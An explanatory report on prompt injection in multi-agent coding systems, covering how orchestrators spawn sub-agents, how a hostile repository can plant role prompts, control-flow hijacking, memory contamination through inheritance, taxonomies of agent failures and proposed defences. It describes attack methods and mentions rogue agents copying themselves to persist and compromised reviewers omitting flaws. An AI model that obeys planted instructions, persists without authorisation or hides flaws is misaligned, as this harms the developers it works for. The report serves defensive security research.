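# Security of multi-agent LLM systems against prompt injection and poisoned sub-agents

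## How an orchestrator creates sub-agents and how outside text can steer it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It can call tools, for instance to open a file, search the web or run a program, then read the results and act again. A multi-agent system uses several agents for one task. Usually one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents (the other agents) and combines their reports. In a fixed team, a developer defines the sub-agents before the task starts, and the orchestrator only chooses among them. Many newer systems also let the orchestrator create sub-agents during the task, which developers call spawning.

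All of these agents read text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, emails and other people's code. If that text contains instructions, an agent may follow them as though its user had typed them. This weakness has been called prompt injection since 2022. With a single agent, the damage is limited to what that agent can access. An orchestrator that follows planted instructions can also misdirect other agents, which have their own access, or create a new agent that follows the attacker's instructions from its first step.

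In the example used throughout, a developer asks a coding orchestrator to review an unfamiliar repository (a folder of source code with its documentation and history) before deciding whether to use it. The developer has never met the people who wrote it.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and sub-agents. On each turn, it combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and whatever has happened so far into one long text, the context. From this context, the model produces either a final answer or a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* diagrams the same cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent.

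*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) divides the agent loop into perception, memory, reasoning and action. Memory matters most for security. Before each reasoning step, the framework builds a new prompt from the agent's instructions, workspace files and retrieved history, so a README the agent opened on its third turn can still affect what it does on its thirtieth.

### Delegation, step by step

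An orchestrator delegates mostly to keep its own context uncluttered. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends a sub-agent when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results, logs or file contents. The sub-agent works in its own context and returns a summary. OpenAI gives the same reason for using sub-agents in Codex, and warns that a main thread full of intermediate output becomes less reliable over time.

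Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, noted in March 2026 that coding agents widely supported this pattern. In Claude Code, the model decides when to delegate based on the user's request, the descriptions of the available sub-agents and the current context. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, in June 2026 Codex still spawned sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, local versions of Codex also delegated when an applicable AGENTS.md file (instructions for coding agents, kept in the repository) or skill (a reusable set of instructions for one kind of job) called for it. This is convenient for developers working in their own code, but in an unfamiliar repository, a stranger's file could cause Codex to create a sub-agent.

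OpenAI's sample prompt for the feature is close to the example here. The user asks Codex to review a code change with one agent per point, such as security, bugs or maintainability, then to wait for all the agents and summarise their results. A similar review of the unfamiliar repository runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness starts the session and loads instruction files. OpenAI describes AGENTS.md files as instructions that travel with the codebase and apply before the agent starts work. *Outside text enters*, and nobody has looked at any code yet.
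2. The orchestrator lists the folders, opens the README and splits the review into parts. *Outside text enters* as tool results, and the plan now depends partly on it.
3. For each part, the orchestrator picks an existing sub-agent or spawns one. *Authority passes on*, because the sub-agent gets tools and permissions. *Outside text can enter* too, since Claude Code and Codex both read definitions of sub-agents from a folder inside the project.
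4. The orchestrator writes the brief. In Claude Code an ordinary sub-agent never sees the conversation and works from this message. *Authority passes on* again: a sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal task direction. If something in the README swayed the orchestrator, the brief can carry the effect along without a word of the original.
5. The sub-agent runs its own loop over source files, test output and documentation. *Outside text enters* here in the greatest volume. By default a Claude Code sub-agent may spawn others, down to three layers below the main conversation, so *authority can pass on* further.
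6. The sub-agent reports back. *Outside text enters* the orchestrator's context at second hand. Anthropic warns that a report can contain text from files the user never reviewed, with instructions aimed at the main conversation.
7. The orchestrator replans. It may accept the report, send a follow-up, call a different agent or start changing files itself. *Authority passes on* with every new assignment.

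*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that pass between agents. Data is the content an agent was asked to produce, and metadata covers status reports, error messages and progress updates. An orchestrator has to respond to metadata when it replans, since it would be of little use if it ignored a report of a failed test run. But if that report draws on text from the repository, the repository's author has some influence over which agent runs next.

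### Choices made at spawning

Spawning a sub-agent settles at least six things, some by the orchestrator's choice and some by the harness's defaults.

The role prompt holds the sub-agent's standing instructions. In Claude Code it is the body of a short definition file, and Anthropic advises teams to keep these files in version control alongside the code. This is sensible within a team, but in a stranger's repository it lets the stranger control the role prompt. Until the user marks the folder as trusted, Claude Code will not run the file's hooks (scripts that fire on certain events) or connect to tool servers that the file defines. If only the hooks are blocked, the sub-agent still runs. Cai and colleagues point out that a malicious predefined prompt corrupts every instance of the role, so the attacker needs to succeed only once.

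A sub-agent can start with fresh context or inherit the orchestrator's. An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts with its role prompt, the brief, a summary of the repository's state and the project's instruction files, though the built-in Explore and Plan agents skip the instruction files. A fork inherits the entire conversation so far, and Claude can start one on its own under the default settings. If the orchestrator has already read hostile text, the fork receives that text word for word.

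A misled sub-agent can do only what its tools allow. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its task needs, so a sub-agent that reviews code should not be able to change it. Claude Code's Explore agent follows this principle and cannot write or edit files. Custom sub-agents, however, inherit most of the main conversation's tools unless their definition narrows the list.

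Sub-agents often receive credentials along with their tools. Credentials are the logins and keys that let an agent act on outside services. When a Claude Code sub-agent's definition names a server the user has already configured, such as one for GitHub, the sub-agent shares the parent's connection. Codex sub-agents inherit the parent's tool servers unless their own file sets others. They also inherit the parent's sandbox, the enforced limit on which files, network connections and programs an agent's actions can reach. When a connection is shared, the outside service may be unable to distinguish a request by the orchestrator from one by a sub-agent that has just read a hostile file.

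By default, a sub-agent that the user defines runs on its parent's model, but both companies suggest cheaper models for lighter work such as scanning files. Most of the outside text comes in through file scanning, so this saving can expose the weakest model to the least trustworthy text.

How long an agent stays corrupted depends on its lifetime. Cai and colleagues contrast agents that keep a session going, which planted text can poison across turns, with agents that do one job and stop, which have a narrower opening for attack that recurs each time they start. Actual products can combine features of both. Each new call in Claude Code creates a new sub-agent, but the orchestrator can resume most finished ones with their full history, and a definition can give a sub-agent a memory folder that persists between conversations.

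### Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve while serving someone else. They named this indirect prompt injection. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their attacks worked on Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines, among other systems, and they listed code repositories as one place to plant instructions. They compared the attack to running arbitrary code, because when a model takes instructions in ordinary language, processing a document can amount to executing it.

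In SQL injection, a similar problem, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries largely solved this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the analogy misleads people because a language model has no equivalent place to put the barrier. The model receives instructions and data as one sequence and only predicts the next token, a small piece of text.

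Developers use special tags to label parts of the context as user text, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags have the intended effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages of reasoning scored 85% on average as the model's own reasoning. With all tags removed, they scored 83%. With the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, they again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, so the model identified their role by how they were written rather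 than by their tags.

Ye and colleagues found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This correlation doesn't show that confusion causes the attack to succeed. The probe measures confusion before the model writes anything.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes the strongest theoretical claim. It proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that map instructions and data into the same internal space without an enforced separation. The proof does not cover models built with such a separation, and it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become.

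Even that separation would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation as an open research problem and adds that hostile data can still do harm through the arguments an agent passes to its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, the orchestrator could use a false statement from the repository's documentation in a command it runs, even if the statement contains no instructions.

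### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing data.

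Hardy argued that the compiler acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own token for the statistics file, and neither token could be used in place of the other.

In the repository review, the orchestrator acts with the developer's authority on information that comes largely from the repository's author. Triedman and colleagues apply Hardy's term, "confused deputy", to the sub-agents in between. When a sub-agent passes on an attacker's request, the request looks to the orchestrator like the output of a trusted agent. David C doubts that a remedy like Hardy's can fix the model itself and describes LLMs as "inherently confusable". A programmer can specify which token the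 compiler uses for each write, but not which sentence in its context a model acts on. The remaining option is to restrict what the model can do once it is confused.

The orchestrator is also badly placed to notice planted instructions, because it delegates to avoid reading the source material itself and sees only the sub-agent's report. If a summary includes the claim "the build script needs network access", that claim may come from the sub-agent's own analysis of the code or from a comment somebody planted there, and the orchestrator can't tell which from the sentence alone. Summarising may helpfully leave out the planted instructions, but it can also discard the evidence that would have revealed them. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that weaker sub-agents' reports often omitted signs of forgery that a stronger orchestrator noticed when it opened the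 same files itself. A person can check afterwards, since Claude Code saves each sub-agent's transcript and Codex lets the user open its threads, but the orchestrator normally works from the summary.

### Three different outcomes

Planted text in the repository can lead to three results that people often discuss as if they were one.

Planted text can misdirect an orchestrator even when its team of agents is fixed. Suppose the review uses one agent that reads files and another that runs code. Text planted in a file can pass through the reader's report and lead the orchestrator to call the code-running agent for a step the developer never asked for, though every agent may be doing its job as designed. Triedman and colleagues studied this attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, in three open-source frameworks. It often worked even where the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection.

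Hostile text can corrupt an existing sub-agent. The orchestrator may choose a sound security reviewer, but if the reviewer reads hostile text partway through its task, it can start working toward the attacker's goal, perhaps by leaving a flaw out of its report. The extent of the damage depends on whether anyone resumes that sub-agent later and whether it has written anything to persistent memory.

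The third possibility is that the orchestrator creates a sub-agent that is hostile from the start. The attacker's text is already in the role prompt, the inherited context or the definition file, so the new agent has no earlier, uncompromised state to return to. Restarting it from the same definition reproduces the problem. Cai and colleagues come close to this case when they warn about predefined prompts and study sub-agents that inherit a compromised parent's memory. In the inherited-memory attack, however, the parent is already compromised when it creates the sub-agent, whereas a hostile definition file in a repository could produce a poisoned sub-agent under an orchestrator that is otherwise working normally.

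## How researchers classify the attacks

An attacker can misdirect a fixed team of agents, corrupt an existing sub-agent or cause a hostile one to be created, but the main published surveys don't classify attacks this way. Some researchers sort attacks by the part of the agent that the attacker targets, and others by the route the attacker's influence takes through the system. Security organisations tend to list kinds of failure. An attack that uses a poisoned repository can therefore fall under several headings.

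### Traps for a single agent

The Google DeepMind researchers Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps* (2026), describe what they call the first systematic framework for hostile content aimed at agents. An agent trap is material in a web page or other digital resource that someone has built to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it. The attacker changes what the agent encounters and leaves the model itself alone. The framework has six classes, one for each target:

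- *Perception.* Content injection traps hide instructions in places that software reads and people normally don't see.
- *Reasoning.* Semantic manipulation traps use loaded wording or framing to push the agent towards a conclusion, without giving it an open command.
- *Memory and learning.* Cognitive state traps plant false material in an agent's stored memories or in the documents it consults.
- *Action.* Behavioural control traps give explicit commands, for instance to send private data to the attacker.
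- *Multi-agent dynamics.* Systemic traps exploit the way many similar agents react to one signal, as when a false headline makes trading agents all sell at once.
- *The human overseer.* Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to get a harmful step past the person who is supposed to check it.

Franklin and colleagues place the sub-agent spawning trap in the action category. The attacker presents a problem that seems to need parallel work or a specialist, and the orchestrator creates an agent for it. In their example, an agent managing a software project reads a repository containing a request for a dedicated reviewer and a role prompt for that reviewer. The new reviewer has the privileges of the system that created it but follows the attacker's prompt. It might vote to approve malicious code or use up the computing budget.

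Franklin and colleagues call the evidence for this attack early and ask for more work on the mechanism. Even "early" overstates the evidence, because the only experiment they cite did not measure how often an orchestrator would create a hostile agent. In that experiment, the control-flow hijacking study by Triedman and colleagues, the attacker steered an orchestrator among existing agents, with success rates of 58–90% depending on the orchestrator.

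Franklin was more confident in a post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, writing that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks. That may be true of the six broad classes, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's treatment of individual traps. Franklin and colleagues describe one systemic trap, in which several agents unknowingly reassemble a divided attack, as more hypothetical for now.

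### Attacks traced through the whole system

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in computer security.) Of these works, 115 had passed peer review or collected at least ten citations. Yang and colleagues use the other 82, less established works mainly to show where the field is heading.

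Their main complaint is that researchers often assume a failure in a multi-agent system was caused by having several agents. They therefore trace each attack from the attacker's starting position, through each point where one agent influences another, to the resulting harm.

An attacker can start in four positions. The author of a web page or repository is outside the system. Other attackers act through an authorised user's access, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the message router. From there, influence can cross six interfaces:

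- admission, when something enters the system;
- message transfer between agents;
- state propagation, when one agent saves information that later affects another;
- authority transfer and action, when an agent delegates a task or uses a privileged tool;
- collective commitment, when several outputs become one decision;
- detection and intervention, where the system's own security checks act.

The harm can take seven forms, including leaks between agents, corrupted group decisions and authority used beyond its original purpose. Eight features of the system's configuration affect how far an attack gets, including which agents can communicate, where the system stores information, who holds authority and whether agents can join during a task.

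Yang and colleagues use control-flow hijacking as their worked example. The attack passes through admission, message transfer and authority transfer. Every handoff can look valid to the agent receiving it, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the instruction back to its origin.

Two of the eight recurring attack paths have been studied most: the spread of malicious influence between agents and the manipulation of group decisions. There is little direct evidence on attacks that exhaust shared resources, disable the system's controls, or use one agent to gradually steer another away from its goal. Benchmarks often include that kind of steering, but few studies show that it produces a lasting, unauthorised change of goal.

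Researchers have also studied how systems recover from attacks much less than how attacks spread. In the repository review, deleting a hostile README would not remove the sub-agents, saved memories or delegated permissions that had already resulted from it.

Yang and colleagues sort defences by what they control: identity and authority, the structure of influence between agents, the detection and containment of attacks, or the flow of stored information. For each defence, they ask which attack path it blocks, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it has to trust and what can be repaired afterwards. A defence that blocks one path may leave another open, so a good result against a single attack does not show that the system is protected.

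Their audit of 44 evaluation works shows that researchers have hardly tested spawning. In 42 of them, the membership was fixed before the run, and the other two allowed only limited spawning under one administrator. The attacker in these evaluations most often controls a member of the team already, whereas the author of a hostile repository starts outside and has to get in.

Few evaluations isolate the effect of using several agents. Yang and colleagues found 21 that studied a failure that can also occur with a single agent, but only six of those compared the two setups. Without that comparison, an evaluation can't show whether using several agents made the attack worse. Yang and colleagues also note that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, roles and protocols, so the extra agents might even have helped.

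### The OWASP and Microsoft lists

OWASP is an open security community best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. In December 2025, it published a Top 10 for agentic applications, meaning software built around LLM agents (OWASP, 2025). More than 100 people contributed, and OWASP had it evaluated by a board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission.

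The ten headings in OWASP's Agentic Top 10 cover hijacked agent behaviour, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. No heading explicitly covers the creation of new agents, though several could apply to it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes compromised prompts and agents among supply chain vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* includes inherited roles and cached credentials under abuse of identity and privilege, which would cover a sub-agent that receives its parent's connections.

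The closest scenario to spawning appears under rogue agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of that heading, includes an agent that copies itself without authorisation to persist. That agent has already gone wrong, whereas the orchestrator in a spawning trap may be working normally when it creates the hostile reviewer. A separate OWASP project, which scores the severity of agent risks, has a heading for agent orchestration and multi-agent exploitation that the Top 10 lacks.

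Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, produced a more detailed scheme in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team catalogued failures from its own tests, had groups across the company vet the results and interviewed outside practitioners. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those that also affect other AI systems.

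Several of their security failures bear directly on sub-agents:

- *Agent compromise* gives an existing agent new instructions, or a model, that an attacker controls.
- *Agent injection* adds a malicious agent to an existing system.
- *Agent flow manipulation* ends, redirects or otherwise alters the sequence in which agents work.
- *Agent provisioning poisoning* tampers with the way new agents are deployed, whether a user, another agent or some other mechanism deploys them.

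The hostile new reviewer fits the definition of provisioning poisoning almost exactly. Bryan and colleagues published that definition nearly a year before *AI Agent Traps* appeared. They list indirect prompt injection separately, as a failure that agents share with other AI systems, and suggest it may be the most significant failure because it can lead to so many others.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories in June, after a year of attacks on deployed systems. Three matter most for this report. In agentic supply chain compromise, a plugin, tool or prompt template carries hostile instructions in ordinary language, with no malicious code for a scanner to find. Goal hijacking redirects an agent through instructions that look like part of its task. Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity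 or extra permissions and the orchestrator doesn't verify the claim.

The remaining additions cover visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, contaminated sessions, abuse of plugin protocols and agents that reveal their own internal design. Microsoft still mentions autonomous agent spawning only among the capabilities that will widen the range of failures as systems acquire them. This was already slightly behind practice, since Willison had found three months earlier that coding agents widely supported sub-agents.

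### The repository review under each scheme

The table applies the four schemes to the developer's review of an unfamiliar repository. Franklin and colleagues themselves classify the hostile new reviewer, and Yang and colleagues trace the hijacked team. The other entries are inferences from the published definitions.

| What happens | Franklin and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | OWASP | Microsoft |
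| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted text makes the orchestrator call an existing code-running agent | Behavioural control | Delegation and authority escalation | Hijacked behaviour; tool misuse | Agent flow manipulation |
| An existing reviewer reads hostile text and omits a flaw from its report | Behavioural control if the text commands; semantic manipulation if it persuades | Admission and compositional injection, if the omission changes the final decision | Hijacked behaviour | Agent compromise |
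| The repository supplies the role prompt for a new, hostile reviewer | Sub-agent spawning trap | Delegation and authority escalation, with propagation if the influence spreads | Supply chain; rogue agents | Agent provisioning poisoning; supply chain compromise |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the creation of the new reviewer. Franklin and colleagues treat it as something one agent was tricked into doing, so they group it with data theft rather than in their multi-agent class. Bryan and colleagues classify it as a weakness in how the system deploys agents. Yang and colleagues treat spawning as a change in the system's membership, which is part of the background to an attack, and they classify the attack itself as a failure of delegation or containment. They cite Cai and colleagues' study of inherited memory under both.

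They also differ in how much access the attacker needs. Franklin and colleagues' attacker only has to publish a repository. In Bryan and colleagues' example of provisioning poisoning, the attacker has broken into the pipeline that creates agents, which is much harder. The gap is smaller in Claude Code and Codex, where anyone who controls the project's folder of sub-agent definitions controls part of that pipeline, provided the harness accepts the attacker's definition file and the orchestrator uses the agent it defines.

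For the corrupted existing reviewer, the dispute is instead over whether the attack is a multi-agent problem. If a single agent reading the same file would have missed the same flaw, Yang and colleagues would call the effect inherited and would not count it as evidence about teams of agents. Bryan and colleagues would classify the attack as agent compromise either way.

The choice of category affects what a security team tests. A team that files the hostile reviewer under supply chain will probably inspect definition files before a session starts, which would miss a role prompt that the orchestrator writes after reading a README. A team that files it under behavioural control would test whether the orchestrator obeys the README's instructions, but might never check which credentials the new agent receives.

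### What a taxonomy can and cannot establish

A taxonomy can show that an attack route is conceivable and, where it cites an experiment or incident, that someone has used it. OWASP links several of its headings to real incidents, which is good evidence that those failures occur outside laboratories. Comparing taxonomies can also reveal a missing case, as the OWASP list does with spawning.

Success rates vary widely within a single category. For data theft, Franklin and colleagues cite one study with success rates above 80% across five web-using agents and another with an average of about 20% on simulated banking tasks. Bryan and colleagues found similar variation within one experiment, in which they planted a false instruction in the memory of an email assistant built on GPT-4o. The instruction worked in four of ten trials. When they kept the same model and category of attack but changed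 the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory, the rate rose above 80%.

The number of papers in a category mostly reflects what researchers chose to study, not how dangerous the attacks are. Yang and colleagues warn that an attack's success in a benchmark does not imply that the failure is common in deployed systems.

Microsoft's 2026 update comes closest to reporting frequency. Its red team found that bypassing human approval was the most consistently exploited failure, and that indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way into a system. But Microsoft published no counts of attempts or successes with these findings, and red teams deliberately look for weaknesses, so their results don't show how often real attacks happen.

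The same summary contains no findings about hostile agents created at run time. This gap, like the single borrowed experiment in *AI Agent Traps*, could mean that spawning attacks are difficult or that hardly anyone has tried them. A lack of testing is the likelier explanation, since nearly all the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited fixed the set of agents in advance.

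## Formal models of what a sub-agent inherits

Hardly anyone has tested what happens when an orchestrator creates new agents during an attack, but Cai and colleagues model it formally in *When Child Inherits*, published in May 2026. They start from one agent that an attacker has already compromised and work out how far the compromise can spread through the agents it creates. They take the first compromise as given, since other researchers have studied prompt injection at length, and don't estimate how likely it is. They also assume that the user's request is honest, that the user can't check every intermediate message, and that the attacker doesn't control the underlying computers.

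### The tree and its rules

The model treats a multi-agent system as a family tree. The main agent, a₀, is the root. Any agent with a *spawn* capability can add a child beneath itself, and every agent except the root has exactly one parent. At creation, the child receives a role, a lifespan, a set of capabilities (such as spawning, delegating or stopping other agents) and one of three memory modes:

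- Under *full inheritance*, the child starts with everything in its parent's memory, including the conversation so far.
- Under *partial inheritance*, it starts with a selection that the parent makes.
- Under *no inheritance*, it starts with none of the parent's memory.

In Claude Code, a fork uses full inheritance. An ordinary sub-agent gets only a brief, which is closest to partial inheritance. Anthropic made forks available by default in interactive sessions in August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

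Cai and colleagues then state three invariants, conditions that a correct system must never break.

The first is *memory isolation*. Let m(a) be the memory of a parent a, and m(b) the memory of its child b. Under full inheritance, m(b) ⊆ m(a), so everything in the child's memory is also in the parent's. Under partial inheritance, m(b) ⊆ σ(a,b), where σ(a,b) is what a selects for b. Under no inheritance, m(b) must be empty. Taken literally, this last rule would stop the child from remembering its own brief, so it makes sense only as a limit on what the child copies from its parent at the start.

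The second covers resources: Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), where ρ(b) is the child's role and τ gives the tools and services each role may use. A sub-agent can access only what its role allows. This applies the principle of least privilege to roles.

The third limits who may stop whom: Terminate(a,b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) ∧ ((a,b) ∈ E ∨ a = a₀). The set κ(a) holds a's capabilities, and E holds the parent-child links. An agent may stop another only if it has the *kill* capability and is either the target's parent or the root. The explanation beneath the formula instead lets a parent stop any of its descendants. The difference matters if a sub-agent and its parent have both gone wrong, because a grandparent other than the root could stop the sub-agent under the explanation but not under the formula.

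The memory rule permits contamination, since a child that copies a planted instruction under full inheritance still satisfies m(b) ⊆ m(a). A harness violates the rule only if it copies more than the chosen mode allows, whether or not that mode was a sensible choice.

### How one entry reaches every descendant

If the planted entry ε is in the root's memory and every spawn copies the parent's memory in full, each child of the root inherits ε and passes it to its own children, so one injection at the root reaches every descendant. Cai and colleagues call this transitive contamination.

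The formal statement leaves out timing. A child that the root spawned before ε arrived has a clean copy. A child with ε in memory also may not obey it, since agents follow planted instructions only some of the time. The result is best read as a worst case for exposure.

A task-oriented agent, which does one job and stops, is harder to contaminate because it starts from a prompt written for its role and receives ε only if that prompt includes the passage containing ε. Cai and colleagues call this a partial barrier, and a misled orchestrator can still bypass it by rewording the attacker's aim in the prompt.

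In the repository review example, the orchestrator opens a README that contains a planted instruction, then creates a security reviewer and a documentation reviewer. The security reviewer creates a dependency checker, which looks at the outside packages the code relies on. To illustrate partial inheritance, suppose the orchestrator gives the security reviewer the README's build notes, including the planted instruction, and gives the documentation reviewer only a list of files. The security reviewer then passes only package names to the dependency checker.

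| Agent | Full inheritance | Partial inheritance | No inheritance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator (root) | Contaminated | Contaminated | Contaminated |
| Security reviewer (child) | Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean |
| Documentation reviewer (child) | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Dependency checker (grandchild) | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |

The middle column depends entirely on what the parents select. Other choices would contaminate anything from one agent to all four.

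"Clean" here means only that the agent inherited nothing harmful. The documentation reviewer will probably still read the planted line when it opens the README as part of its job. The table also tracks contamination only from parent to child. If the dependency checker were the first to read hostile text, its report could carry that text up to its parent, though inheritance would not. The model does not formalise the messages that agents exchange while they work, so it omits the channel used in control-flow hijacking.

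### Cleaning the parent does not clean a running child

A sub-agent that inherits memory works from a snapshot of its parent's memory. If a spawns b at time t₀, then b holds a's memory as it stood at t₀, and later changes to a's memory do not reach b.

If the developer removes the planted line from the orchestrator's context after all three sub-agents have started, the sub-agents still have it under full inheritance. If the security reviewer then spawns a helper, that helper inherits the line too. Only new children of the orchestrator would start without it. Useful corrections are lost in the same way. If the orchestrator is given a warning about the build script after t₀, the warning never reaches a reviewer that is already running. Narrower inheritance reduces what can go stale, but Cai and colleagues point out that it does not update what the child did receive.

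They did not measure how often a child acts on outdated context. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) measured this in *The Delegation Danger Band* for mistakes that involved no attacker. They gave small Qwen3 models enough evidence to solve each task. In one condition, the model also received a correct earlier conclusion and up to 32 copies of a conclusion that its parent had since withdrawn. With 32 copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was 19 percentage points less accurate than when it started fresh. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were 15 and 13 points more accurate, because they could still use the correct conclusion.

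The larger models lost that advantage when the researchers removed the correct conclusion and left only the withdrawn one. All four models then followed the withdrawn conclusion in 69–97% of cases, even though the evidence they had was enough to reach the right answer. This condition more closely resembles that of a running sub-agent, which never receives its parent's correction. The models were small and the tasks artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial coding agent, but they are evidence against expecting a more capable sub-agent to notice stale context by itself.

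### Demonstrations on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues tested their ideas in four demonstrations on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. They ran it in an isolated container with mostly default settings, turned on command-line access and connected it to a server on Discord, a chat service.

To test inheritance, the researchers gave the main agent a harmless standing rule to read out a particular file whenever a certain word came up. They then had it spawn a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, without telling the sub-agent about the rule. When the word came up, the sub-agent read out the file, including text the researchers had added after creating it.

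For resources, they told a sub-agent to run a program and set it to start at every login, although the sub-agent's starting prompt had nothing to do with running commands. The sub-agent did both, and the program ran after the next restart.

In the stale-state case, the main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a sub-agent was overwriting it. This fault differs from the one in the snapshot argument because the main agent had the outdated view and nobody had cleaned a parent. The claim that a running child keeps acting on an instruction its parent has dropped therefore rests on reasoning about snapshots and has not been tested directly.

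For termination, a user told one sub-agent in chat to stop a sibling that was partway through a longer job, and it did.

In each demonstration, the researchers simulated the attack with their own instructions. This fits a threat model that assumes the compromise has already happened, but none of the demonstrations began with an agent reading a hostile repository.

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five reproduced the core behaviour. They conclude that the fault lies in the framework and that changing the model would not fix it. This is reasonable evidence that the problem isn't limited to one company's model. However, they report no success rates, so it is unclear how often the attacks work. A model that obeyed the inherited rule once in twenty attempts would look the same in their results as one that obeyed every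 time.

The inheritance result also depends on a setting. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Sub-agents*, as of May 2026, ordinary sub-agents started with a clean transcript by default. Only thread-bound sub-agents, which stay attached to a chat thread so the user can keep talking to them, copied the parent's conversation by default, and only the Discord channel supported them. If the tested version had the same defaults, the Discord set-up explains the full copying, and Cai and colleagues' claim that a spawned OpenClaw sub-agent receives its parent's complete state is too broad. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, which describes the software in autumn 2026, lists the same defaults.

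Another default has become riskier. In May, OpenClaw's sub-agents could not create their own sub-agents unless the user changed a setting. Under OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, also from the autumn, they can do so by default until the tree is five layers deep. Where those layers copy context in full, a planted entry can now spread through more of them.

Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, fare better, which Cai and colleagues attribute to missing features rather than deliberate protection. Both create only task-oriented sub-agents, so an attacker has no persistent sub-agent to turn against its siblings. Each child starts from a prompt for its role and whatever else the parent includes. Stale state remains a problem in both, and neither enforces a link between a sub-agent's role and its tools, although Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords.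 A later version of either framework could lose this advantage if it adds persistent sub-agents.

### The proposed remedies

Cai and colleagues match each failure with a remedy and explain how the remedy would have stopped the corresponding demonstration. They report no measurements of a working version.

The main remedy is an Agent Capability Registry, a central record of what each agent may do. When a parent spawns a child, it registers the child's capabilities and the tools that go with its role. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, and a parent cannot grant anything it lacks. Whenever the child tries to use a tool or perform an operation such as spawning, software outside the model checks the entry and allows or blocks the attempt.

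This would change current practice. OpenClaw gives each sub-agent the tool policy of its parent or of a chosen target agent, then removes a fixed set of tools whatever the sub-agent's role. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) reports experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in which sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions.

Because the entry is fixed, planted text cannot cause the system to widen it. But nobody can narrow a child's access either if the child starts to look suspicious, so the only response left is to stop the child. The registry grants permission to stop a named child, but that child does not yet exist when its parent's entry becomes final, so the registry would have to consult the tree at the time of the request. The proposal mentions such checks but does not work them out.

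With role-scoped memory, a child agent inherits only the parts of its parent's memory that its role is cleared to see. The harness divides that memory into segments and labels each one, for example as public, task-local or privileged. In the joke-teller's case, the file-reading rule would be task-local to the main agent, so the joke-teller would not inherit it.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the labels are accurate when the harness writes each segment, and they leave that problem to future work. Even accurate labels might not help with a hostile repository, because they rank information by how sensitive it is. A stranger's public README isn't sensitive, so it would pass the filter into every child. Keeping it out would require a second label recording where the text came from or how far to trust it.

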